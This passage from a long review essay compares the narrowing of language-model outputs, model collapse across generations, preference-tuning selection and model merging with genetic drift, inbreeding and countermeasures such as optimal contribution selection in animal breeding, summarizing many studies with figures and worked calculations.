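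The models had mostly stopped recognizing which answer expressed the other side, but further training on recognition alone restored much of their ability to give that answer. Their default answers stayed mostly the same. In this respect, the loss is more like the reversible part of a breeding population's loss than the disappearance of a gene variant. The experiment deliberately used a single one-sided signal, whereas developers usually combine many objectives. It therefore shows what a preference signal can do, but not how much of the narrowing in a released model it causes.

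## Similarity observed across released models and their users

If one model's answers become less varied, it would matter less if other models narrowed toward different answers, because a user could switch models to get variety, much as a breeder can cross two inbred lines. Studies of released models suggest that switching adds some variety, but less than asking another person would.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

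In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had typed to a chatbot. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and report 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, with 1 as the highest possible score.

Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto, which is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

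These similarities look high partly because answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues use a baseline of 0.1–0.2, the similarity between answers to different requests, which almost any sensible pair of answers to the same request would exceed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a stricter baseline in the answers of 43 of the original models. They found that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70–0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20–32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, so those answers are still more similar than the stricter baseline, but by less than the original baseline suggests.

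The best-known example in the original study, by Jiang and colleagues, is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and found a river in 90% of the answers from the 43 models and weaving in only 3%. Jiang and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe the answers as forming two groups, one about a river and one about a weaver, but the answers were even more concentrated on one idea than that description suggested. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve topics on newer models, answers about time were again among the least varied.

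People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be repeating a common human choice. Neither study measured how much people's answers to the same requests would vary.

### Comparisons with people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different companies. In the alternative uses test, participants list unusual uses for an object such as a fork. In forward flow, they write a chain of words, each prompted by the last. In the divergent association task, they list ten unrelated words. The table gives the average distance between the responses of two models or two people, where a larger number means more variety.

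| Test | Between models | Between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two tests and lower on forward flow. Differences in format explain part of the gap in variety. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers to the alternative uses test, the effect size fell to 1.1.

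They also compared five Llama models, all made by Meta, with the unrelated models. The average distance was 0.441 among the Llama models and 0.445 among the unrelated models, a difference easily explained by chance. Choosing models from different companies therefore added almost no variety on this test. Telling the models to be as original and bold as possible raised the distance between unrelated models to 0.576, still well below the human figure. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers still proposed similar solutions, mostly digital ones.

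*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, Harvard, 2025) tests whether one model can stand in for a varied group of people. It draws on an earlier experiment in which people chose which of 88 colors best fitted a word, such as "chalk". Each person chose twice, so the researchers could separate differences between people from one person's inconsistency. Murthy and colleagues simulated groups with ten open models by varying the prompt or the randomness of the output, but no model matched the diversity of the human group.

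In a second task, participants judged which concepts were more alike, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Only a few models reached the human level of variety, and none of them had been preference-tuned. Tuned models usually had as much variety as their untuned counterparts or less, though some tuned Gemma models had more. But most untuned models also fell short of the human level, so preference tuning can't explain the whole gap.

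### Comparisons with the source material

Book reviews let researchers compare model output with the kind of text that models learn from. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that models tended to write only positive reviews of books whose reception had been mixed. The test used 742 books from Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each. Changing the prompt or the sampling method did not solve the problem, and Wu and colleagues suspect that alignment training causes it. They also found that models' computer code narrowed toward efficient solutions, which is an improvement.

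*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) later replicated the result for reviews, but only partly. GPT-4.1 gave the most favorable reviews of the models tested, while Gemini 2.5 gave lower average ratings than the human reviewers. The generated reviews were still more alike in meaning than the human ones. Excessive praise may therefore be specific to particular models, while low variety is more general.

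Answers to factual questions show a similar narrowing. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that leading models often kept returning to a few standard answers when many were valid.

### Are models becoming more alike?

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It measured the distance between answers from models that different companies released at around the same time. That distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the alternative uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the requests from the Hivemind study.

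Both declines could occur without the models converging. Geneticists face the same problem when they compare two flocks. Two birds from different flocks differ partly for the same reasons as two birds from one flock, so geneticists subtract the average difference within flocks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for a similar calculation on 18 recent models. Two answers to the same request were 0.101 apart on average if they came from one model and 0.176 apart if they came from different models, so only 0.075 reflects differences between the models. Patel and colleagues could not make this correction because they collected one answer per model for each prompt, and their distances would fall if each model repeated itself more.

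Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures to compare 15 open models from five families, released from 2024 to 2026. They found that models do repeat themselves more, with variety within a model falling on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but differences between models grew on 14 of 21. Answers from different models became 10% closer when compared by embeddings, in line with the results of Patel and colleagues, but 9.6% further apart when matched sentence by sentence. The sentence measure agreed better than embeddings with people's judgments of shared meaning, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.42, although this test covered only 90 pairs of answers.

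Differences grew most in how models end their answers. A user might notice these differences without getting any new ideas from them. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the variety of factual knowledge in model outputs had generally risen over time but was still below that of a basic web search.

### What people write with AI help

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes three early experiments from 2024. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote with an instruction-tuned model produced less varied essays as a group. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence in brainstorming, even though each user felt more productive.

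These experiments limited how people could use the AI, and most gave them little reason to stand out. Jo and Raghavan addressed both problems in two preregistered randomized trials (*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 2026). In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each trial could consult GPT-5 mini freely. The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus for originality and the other half one for technical quality.

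Submissions written with AI were again significantly more alike than those written without it on 19 of 28 tests, which covered seven embedding models, both bonuses and both trials. Most participants asked the AI for at least one complete draft. On average across the embedding measures, the first drafts were 43% more similar to one another than the final submissions, so people's later changes restored much of the variety. In the story trial, the final texts written with AI no longer shared more wording than the others, but they were still more alike on the embedding measures.

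The originality bonus made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures, though still less varied than pitches by people working alone. In the smaller story trial, its effect was not statistically significant. Participants offered this bonus copied less of the AI's text, and their work scored somewhat lower on technical quality. The two bonuses differed in competitiveness as well as in goal, since only the most original quarter won the originality bonus, whereas anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus.

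People who copied little from the AI generally wrote stories as varied as those written without it. Participants chose how much to copy, so this doesn't show that copying less would make any given person's story more distinctive. More experienced AI users tended to copy more, so familiarity with the tools may not make stories less similar.

### Several varieties in one region

Everyone in these trials used the same model, like farmers in a region who all plant one variety. With models, as with crops, the number available matters less to diversity than how many people use each one. The figures from Qiu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what a second model would add if people submitted its answers unedited. With one model, the average distance between two people's texts is 0.101. If half the people switch to another model, two people chosen at random use different models half the time,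 and the average rises by 37% to about 0.139. If 10% switch, the average rises by 13%.

Planting several varieties also helps less if breeders developed them from the same stock, as seed companies did before the 1970 corn blight, or selected them for the same goal. AI developers may likewise start from similar web text, train on the same models' outputs, or reward answers that please similar raters.

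### Shared pretraining data

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping collections of web text, such as Common Crawl, as one likely cause of similarity. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, where they gave three base models the start of a metaphor to complete. The answers were fairly varied, but became much more alike when the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as a chatbot might. All three models then most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

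Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal or strengthen such preferences but cannot introduce new ones. Their results limit this claim. A single training example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, but five to seven copies made the model use the comparison. Commercial fine-tuning sets can contain millions of examples and could easily repeat an idea that often.

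Base models may also have learned from the output of tuned models, because the web now contains a great deal of chatbot text. A habit that began in preference tuning could therefore reach another company's model through its pretraining data. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining included more chatbot text, but they did not analyze the sources of the pretraining text.

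Their base models also produced different metaphors for time. With the chatbot-style opening, Llama 3.1 called time a river in 87% of answers, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76%. Among the 43 released models that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, a river appeared in 90% of answers and a thief in under 5%. The prompts differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that pretraining makes a few answers likely and that later training helps determine which one becomes most common.

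### Shared tuning data and preferences

Two models can grow more alike during tuning even if they started from different base models. Qiu and colleagues followed Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. The average distance between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after direct preference optimization. But both training pipelines come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the models share more than a preference for certain answers. Some of the fall may also come from each model repeating itself more. Over the same stages, the two models' opening and closing phrases became less alike.

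Reward models could cause convergence by scoring some answers above others that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models prompted as judges. The automated scores agreed less well with people's average ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them.

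Some of this drop is a statistical effect. Any score will correlate less with quality when quality barely varies, just as muzzle length explains little about breathing within a dog breed whose muzzles are all very short. Yet even a small error in the reward can matter, because preference tuning with a weak penalty can make a model almost always choose an answer whose reward is only slightly higher. If several developers used reward models with the same error, their models would favor the same answer even if it were no better than the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues did not train models on these scores, so they did not test whether this happens.

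### What observation leaves undecided

Similar outputs do not show which of these causes produced them, and some apparent similarity needs no shared cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74–0.82 across 568 yes-or-no questions. It suggests shared training data, similar preference tuning and similar architecture as causes. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the shared outcome alone can make errors correlate. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random probabilities that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions resolve as yes. Their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.86.

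A breeder could separate the effects of ancestry and selection criteria by taking two unrelated populations and breeding part of each toward one goal and part toward another. Researchers could do the same with language models by pretraining two models on separate text, then tuning one copy of each on ratings from one group and another copy on ratings from a group with different tastes. Similarities among the four resulting models would be better explained by shared pretraining if the models resembled each other mainly by pretraining text, and by shared preferences if they did so mainly by rater group. Dierking and colleagues did part of this experiment when they tuned copies of one model toward opposite answers and the copies moved apart. They did not vary the pretraining text, so their results can't show which influence is stronger.

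## Experiments on successive generations of models

Most of the evidence about successive models, each trained on an earlier one's outputs, comes from exact mathematical models and small networks. Only a few experiments have used language models.

### Finite samples as genetic drift

Suppose a model writes M stories and a new model learns only from those. A kind of story with frequency p is missing from the sample with probability (1 − p)^M. If one story in 1,000 has a ghost narrator, a sample of 200 contains no such story 82% of the time. When that happens, a new model that copies the observed frequencies exactly will never write one, and neither will its successors.

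*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) proves that for the simplest text model, which draws every word independently, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard description of genetic drift.

The usual measure of diversity here is H, the chance that two random outputs differ. If the new model has n training examples, the chance that two of its outputs copy the same one is 1/n, so each generation multiplies H by (1 − 1/n). With n = 200, H falls by 0.5% per generation and takes about 138 generations to halve. Genetic variance would fall at the same rate in an idealized herd of 100 animals. The ghost stories, by contrast, will probably disappear in the first generation.

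Total collapse, with only one output left, takes longer still. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an expected time proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the starting distribution, which keeps growing with the number of possible outputs. This estimate is right for two outputs but too high for many. The ancestry of n training examples goes back to a single common ancestor in about 2n generations on average, however many kinds of output there were at the start. The paper's conclusion still holds, because with trillions of training examples even 2n generations means trillions of models.

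### Discarding or keeping old data

In many early experiments on model collapse, researchers discarded all the old data after each generation. By Riis's formulas, drift removes 1/M of the diversity when a batch of M new samples replaces all the text, but α²/M when it replaces only a fraction α. Replacing half the text therefore cuts the loss to a quarter.

If developers keep all earlier data and add a batch of the same size each generation, the new batch makes up half of the second training set, a third of the third, and so on. The successive losses of diversity are then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on of the loss from one generation of ordinary drift. Over any number of generations, they add up to less than that one generation's loss.

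Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved a similar result for models that fit a bell curve. The expected variance settles at 98% of its original value if each round adds 100 samples to the pool, and at 84% if each round adds 10. If each round replaces the old data, the variance shrinks to zero. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2 language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 real examples, then on successive models' outputs. Predictions of real text got steadily worse when new outputs replaced the old data, but not when they were added to it. When data accumulated but each model trained on a fixed-size sample of the pool, results in several settings fell between those two. These tests measured prediction error, which doesn't directly show how varied the models' answers were.

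*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that a series of models trained only on fresh outputs needs ever larger samples to avoid collapse. It treats the series as a random walk whose step size depends on the sample size. By the drift formula, starting with 200 samples and doubling the number every generation would limit the total loss of diversity to about 1%. Adding another 200 samples each generation instead would slow the loss but never stop it.

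### How trained networks depart from drift

A trained network does not exactly reproduce the frequencies in its training data. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, the biologist Giorgio Gilestro compared small networks with the exact drift process. Two networks that generate sequences assigned some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts but also produced spurious items. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than drift predicts.

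An image generator learned to draw the ten handwritten digits in three stroke thicknesses, making 30 kinds. When each new copy trained only on the previous copy's images, the 30 kinds became a single blurred shape within 15 generations. All 30 survived when real digits made up about 10% of each training set.

Gilestro reproduced both departures by adding one adjustable setting to the exact model. For the sequence networks, the setting works like mutation toward a fixed set of frequencies. For the image generator, it makes common outputs more common, much as plain gradient ascent favors whichever good answer is already most likely. Measured diversity can mislead for the sequence networks, because a network may still produce every kind of item while getting their proportions badly wrong.

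### The number of real examples

Gilestro calculated where diversity settles if every generation trains on n outputs of its parent and m real examples, which act like immigrants into a small herd. When m is much smaller than n, the fraction of the real data's diversity that remains is

2m / (2m + 1).

This follows from tracing two outputs back through the generations. In each generation, the chance that they come from the same training example is about 1/n, where n is the sample size, and the chance that one of them comes from a fresh real example is about 2m/n. The second event is therefore 2m times as likely to happen first, regardless of n. If it does, the two outputs are as likely to differ as two real examples.

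One real example per generation thus preserves 2/3 of the diversity, and ten preserve 20/21, or 95%. The formula gives the same answer whether those ten examples are about 5% of a training set of 200 or 0.0005% of a set of two million. Conservation biologists have a similar rule of thumb of one migrant per generation.

The formula describes the final level of diversity, which a model approaches over roughly n/(2m + 1) generations. With ten real examples, that is about 10 generations for n = 200 but about 95,000 for n = two million. In the second case, drift would be negligible over any realistic number of generations, with or without the real examples.

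Preserving rare items takes far more than ten real examples per generation. An item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 appears in only 0.02% of random pairs, so losing it hardly changes H. Ten real examples would include it about once in 1,000 generations. With 10,000 examples, there is a 63% chance of including it in any one generation, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000. Gilestro also found that choosing the examples by topic helps. With 1,000 items divided into ten topics, taking all the examples from one topic preserved about half of its rare items, while spreading the same number of examples over all ten preserved 7%.

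The count rule comes from the exact model. Experiments with small networks confirmed that real data reduce collapse, but they did not reproduce the formula, and the paper did not test it on language models.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) tests whether a larger training set can bring a model's performance up to what real data alone would achieve. It finds that the share of synthetic data matters, including in tests with the small language model GPT-2, and that any lasting share prevents this. The result need not contradict the rule, because a model can keep 95% of the variety in its source and still fall short of what real data alone would achieve. Kazdan and colleagues found that a little synthetic data improved predictions when real examples were scarce, but any amount made them worse when real examples were plentiful.

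### Merging models

Model merging combines several trained models into one, usually by averaging their weights. It is the nearest counterpart to mating in a series of models, but averaging dilutes traits that only one parent model has. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that if offspring were a blend of their parents, each cross would halve a rare advantage. Genes avoid this dilution because a parent passes on a variant whole or not at all.

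Suppose one of four models produces a certain item with probability 1 in 1,000 and the others never do. If a new model is trained on 100 outputs from one of the four, chosen at random, there is a 2.4% chance that its training data includes the item. If the 100 outputs come from an equal mixture of all four, the chance is 2.5%. Using four parents therefore gives almost no extra protection against losing the item. Ordinary merging averages the models' weights, not their outputs, so this calculation applies to it only by analogy.

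Gilestro tested merging on language models that shared a base model but had separate adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on different tasks. On easy tasks with a base of half a billion parameters, merging three of these specialists gave an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. With a base of 7 billion parameters, merging gave 0.87 and the best specialist 0.81. On harder tasks with the larger base, averaging the specialists only matched the best one, at 0.41, while sending each question to the right specialist reached 0.50.

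Merging failed when the parents had learned incompatible ways to answer the same kind of question, such as "yes/no" and "1/2". Long separate training did not by itself make merging fail. In one test, two image classifiers that had each forgotten half of the categories scored about 0.50, but averaging them produced a model that scored 0.955. Across 39 pairs of language-model specialists, the best predictor of a bad merge was how often the parents gave different answers to the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.45. The distance between their weights did not detectably predict bad merges.

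A longer test followed three lines of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model for six generations. In each generation, every line learned a new skill from 300 examples and practiced earlier skills on 150 old examples. Some lines also merged with a current model from another line or with their own stored ancestor from three generations back.

| Merging rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
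| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged model | 0.79 |
| Merge in the early generations only | 0.79 |
| Merge with own ancestor | 0.66 |
| Merge with a current model every generation | 0.27 |

Merging with the ancestor worked much better than merging with a current model in all three repetitions, perhaps because the ancestor shared its descendant's ways of answering. These lines may also have merged less often, since a line has no ancestor that old in its first generations. Merging with an ancestor was still clearly worse than not merging. The experiment gives a reason to choose partners carefully if merging is necessary, but no evidence that stored models improve a line that is already learning well.

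Merging sped up early progress. Lines that could decline a merge started ahead of lines that never merged, 0.68 to 0.60, but the advantage was gone by the end. These scores measure how many skills a model keeps, not how varied its answers are.

### Selection in public text

The experiments on drift and merging did not generally favor some outputs over others. But people and ranking systems choose which text to publish, and later models learn from what they choose. Riis studied this selection with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. The models in this study also look several words ahead before publishing. The outcome depends on whether text is published for resembling what is already common or for meeting an independent standard of quality.

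Suppose a model sees only the previous two words, so it can't tell whether a bracket opened four words earlier still needs closing. If what gets published merely reflects what is common, opening and closing brackets gradually stop matching. The text becomes so simple that considering a longer stretch of it would not help anyone predict it. The longer pattern can survive if a checker favors text with matched brackets.

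In a matched numerical test, Riis measured how much of the text's structure a short-memory model would miss. This amount fell almost to zero under the first rule and leveled off above zero under the second. The paper gives that level as 2.57 bits in one place and 0.109 in another, so only the direction of the result is clear.

Long-range structure is different from diversity. Riis proves that the measure of long-range structure is highest for a single text, repeated endlessly, in which every short sequence of words occurs exactly once per repetition. Rewarding quality can therefore preserve complicated patterns while leaving very few different texts.

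An illustration with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction shows a similar trade-off. An n-gram model used the previous two words as context and was trained on 120,000 words or word pieces of its own output in each of ten generations. Without selection, rare word sequences disappeared and the prose became more generic. A filter favoring text that the model could continue for five more words kept more of the original sequences usable, but made the text more repetitive. Riis does not claim that modern language models behave like n-gram models.

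Gilestro reports a related simulation in which 60 agents worked on an artificial problem. When selection rewarded agreement with the other agents, the group converged on a poor solution. That outcome follows almost directly from the selection rule, but it would matter in practice if developers used models to judge one another without an outside check.

### Retraining on preferred outputs

Some image generators offer four pictures for each request, and the user chooses one to enlarge. At least one public dataset collects these choices. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if each new model trains on such selections. They assume that a person picks one of K candidates, each with probability proportional to exp(reward).

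When K is very large, t rounds give the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1/t, the same result as natural-gradient training for a time t. Suppose two kinds of picture start out equally common and one has a reward one point higher. Over five rounds, the share of the higher-reward kind rises to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%, and the variance of the reward falls to under 3% of its starting value.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(reward) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Progress in breeding also depends on how much variation remains.

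They tested this on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an airplane, the generator was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. Although this reward did not depend on which class it was, the classes still became very unequal, another correlated response, apparently because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

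### How much real data selection requires

Real data can stop this collapse. With two-thirds real data in each round, Ferbach and colleagues found that the class proportions stayed roughly equal while the average reward still rose before leveling off. They prove that the model stays within a fixed KL distance of the reference data if the real share exceeds

1 − 1/K.

The threshold share of real data is one half if people choose between two candidates and three-quarters if they choose among four. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that above this threshold the series of models approaches a single end point, which small changes in the reward barely move. Without any real data, a tiny change in the reward can lead to a very different result, because it can break a tie between two top-scoring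 outputs.

Meeting the threshold guarantees stability, but smaller shares of real data also help. If a fraction α of each training set is real, every output keeps at least α times its frequency in the real data. In the example with two kinds of picture, 10% real data would keep the less popular kind at 7.7% indefinitely.

How well real data counters preference selection depends on its share of the training data, whereas for drift the number of real examples matters. In an ideal model that trains on two million outputs, ten real examples per generation would eventually preserve 95% of diversity against drift. But if people also preferred one kind of picture by one point, the same ten examples would leave the other kind at only about 0.0004%. The number of real examples is therefore a poor guide to how much real data a series of preference-tuned models needs.

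### Several preferences and several models

Using more than one preference signal can also prevent collapse. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) use a second reward for some of the choices. If the two rewards favor clearly different outputs and each choice draws on many candidates, both kinds of output survive even without real data. Each kind's share of the output approaches the share of choices made with the reward that favors it. If the rewards favor similar outputs, the model can converge on a single compromise.

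On CIFAR-10, the model ended with about 1.0 effective classes under one preference, 3.0 under two equally weighted preferences, and 5.4 under five. (These are exponentials of the published entropies, another version of the effective number.) But when one of two preferences made only 30% of the choices, the model again ended with about one effective class. In a GPT-2 test with two preferred text lengths, output lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart.

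The number of candidates in each choice can determine whether a minority taste survives. In an original calculation, suppose 30% of choices come from people who always choose type A if it is available, and 70% from people who always choose type B if it is available. With very many candidates, A settles at 30% of the output. With four, it settles at about 12%. With two, it disappears, because a rare type with share a appears in about 2a of all pairs and its supporters judge only 30% of them, so its next share is about 0.6a. The two-candidate case matters because preference tuning often uses pairs.

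Real developers also train their models on the outputs of one another's models. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two models trained this way still reach a stable state if both use enough real data. But increasing the share of human-selected outputs in one model's training data can make it match its own users' preferences less well, because its outputs change the other model, whose outputs are then used to train the first.

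### Resemblance to commercial pipelines

Pretraining differs most from the simple experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers keep existing real text after each model, filter what they add and use larger datasets over time. The pretraining data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in three versions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore expect no catastrophic loss of performance, though they expect some rare content to disappear.

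Later training relies much more on other models' outputs. Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98% of the data used for alignment, the stage that includes preference tuning, were synthetic. But developers usually check or select such data, and may return to the same base model for each new version. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates new prompts, has a strong labeler answer them, and trains the same base model afresh on everything collected so far. Each version therefore starts with the base model's full variety, as if a breeder could go back to the founding animals every generation.

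*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* likewise finds that an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse by adding information that the series lacks. Both papers define collapse as worse performance, so a model could pass their tests and still give less varied answers.

Commercial series have also had few generations so far and train on very large samples, so drift would remove little of the common variety. Selection can remove most of it in five rounds, as in the example of the two kinds of picture. If a commercial series is losing common kinds of answers, the preference signal is a more likely cause than sampling. No published experiment has tested this by following a series of full-sized language models through repeated preference tuning with and without selection.

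## Breeders' countermeasures and how well they work

Breeders can try to preserve diversity by keeping more parents, changing how they score candidates, restricting which pairs mate, or bringing in stock from elsewhere. Most tests of these measures are simulations, because a real-world comparison would take decades and require a matching population bred without the measure.

In *Strategies to improve on selection based on estimated breeding values* (2026), Pook, Hassanpour and colleagues compared many of the measures on one simulated population, with genomic scores for 1,000 candidates per generation. Their baseline was *truncation selection*, which takes the highest-ranked candidates, in this case 40 males and 100 females. Over 50 generations, it raised average merit by 26 genetic standard deviations and average inbreeding from 0.06 to 0.68, and reduced genetic variance to about 8% of its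 starting value. Variance usually falls faster in simulations than in real herds, so the differences between measures are more reliable than these totals.

### Keeping more parents

The simplest measure is to select less strictly. *Long-Term Evaluation of Breeding Scheme Alternatives for Endangered Honeybee Subspecies* tested 100 combinations of selection strength for queens and sires, in populations of 200, 500 and 1,000 colonies a year. Moderate selection gave the highest total gain after 100 years.

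The best strength of selection depended on population size. With 200 colonies, most of the schemes that combined high long-term gain with inbreeding below 1% per generation used a third or a quarter of the queens as mothers. In larger populations, about a sixth was enough. The response to selection depends on the share of candidates chosen, but inbreeding depends on how many are chosen. Choosing a sixth gives 167 mothers from 1,000 queens but 33 from 200.

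Gentler selection slows early gains. After 15 years, schemes that used a quarter of the queens had gained 10% less than those that used a tenth, and schemes that used a third had gained 14% less. Robertson's limit is highest when half of all candidates are kept, but it applies only over unlimited time. Every scheme within 5% of the best 100-year gain kept a smaller share than that and lost more than 63% of its genetic variance. The simulation left out new mutations, which would have replaced some of the lost variance.

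Pook and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Keeping 30% fewer parents raised gain by 10% after 15 generations but raised inbreeding by 42%. The lead in gain disappeared between generations 35 and 50. Keeping more parents than the baseline barely improved gain even after 50 generations. Breeders therefore look for ways to keep more diversity with the same amount of selection.

### Optimal contribution selection

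*Optimal contribution selection* decides how many offspring each candidate should have, taking into account both its merit and its relatedness to the other parents. Breeders list each candidate's share of the next generation in a vector c, its estimated breeding value in a vector g, and the relationships between all candidates in a table A. They then choose the shares that maximize

average merit = c'g

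while keeping

average relatedness = c'Ac ÷ 2

below a cap. *Whole-genome sequence data uncover loss of genetic diversity due to selection* gives both formulas. The first multiplies each candidate's share by its merit and adds the results. The second multiplies the shares of every two candidates by their relationship, adds these products, and halves the total. The relationship is 0 for unrelated animals, 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for an animal with itself, if none of them is inbred. Because the sum includes each animal paired with itself, heavy use of one bull raises average relatedness even if he has no relatives in the herd.

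Suppose a breeder can use two full brothers, each with a breeding value of +400 kg of milk, and an unrelated bull with +360 kg. The table compares three ways to divide the matings among the bulls, leaving out the cows.

| Plan | Each brother's share | Outsider's share | Average merit | Average relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best two bulls | 50% | 0% | 400 kg | 0.375 |
| One brother and the outsider | 50% and 0% | 50% | 380 kg | 0.25 |
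| Optimal shares, cap of 0.24 | 37% | 26% | 390 kg | 0.24 |

The optimal plan lowers merit by 10 kg and average relatedness by more than a third. It also has higher merit and lower relatedness than the second plan, because two brothers carry more variants between them than one does. If the breeder lowers the cap to 0.22, the outsider's share rises to 35%, more than either brother's, although he has the lowest merit of the three.

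Breeders repeat the calculation each generation and raise the cap slowly. Gautason, Sahana and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of kinship matrices on genetic gain and inbreeding*, raised it by half a percentage point per generation, which corresponds to an effective population size of 100. Breeders can also replace the cap with a penalty, subtracting a multiple of average relatedness from average merit, as in *The effect of genomic information on optimal contribution selection*.

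Estimates of the benefit vary widely. Early simulations found up to 60% more gain than truncation selection at the same inbreeding rate, according to *A fast Newton–Raphson based iterative algorithm for large scale optimal contribution selection*. In the simulation by Pook and colleagues, a cap on the males' side raised 50-generation gain by 2.3% and reduced the rise in inbreeding by 10%. A version with a penalty, which also planned the matings, raised gain by 4.5% and reduced the rise in inbreeding by 26%, but it lagged slightly behind the baseline for about 25 generations. *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs* found inbreeding rates 3–10% lower with little change in gain, and *Restructuring breeding programs 2* found about the same gain with either method.

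The recent figures are probably lower partly because truncation selection picks fewer whole families when it uses genomic scores than when it uses BLUP. The early comparisons also held inbreeding equal, unlike the recent ones. A breeder who reduces inbreeding can then keep fewer parents, which gives up some of that reduction for faster progress.

Breeding programs can rarely follow the optimal plan exactly. For instance, a sow has a whole litter or none, and pig breeders may not know in advance which sows will be ready to mate. In *Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised*, Henryon, Ostersen and colleagues (2015) simulated a pig program under such restrictions, and most versions kept 67–99% of the method's extra gain. The benefit largely disappeared when the calculation left out offspring too young to breed, because it did not account for how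 heavily the breeders had already used those offspring's parents.

Gautason and colleagues got more genetic gain for the same amount of inbreeding when they measured relatedness from DNA instead of pedigrees. This fits what happened in the Dutch-Flemish Holstein program, which limited relatedness in the pedigree while inbreeding measured from DNA markers rose faster.

Pook and colleagues also tested a simpler substitute, which lowers a candidate's score if it is closely related to the animals that would be selected on merit alone. Giving this relatedness a weight of 17.5% made gain after 50 generations 4.3% higher and the rise in inbreeding 16% smaller, without reducing gain in the early generations. Breeders need only one extra number per candidate, so this may be the most practical version.

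### Extra weight on rare favorable variants

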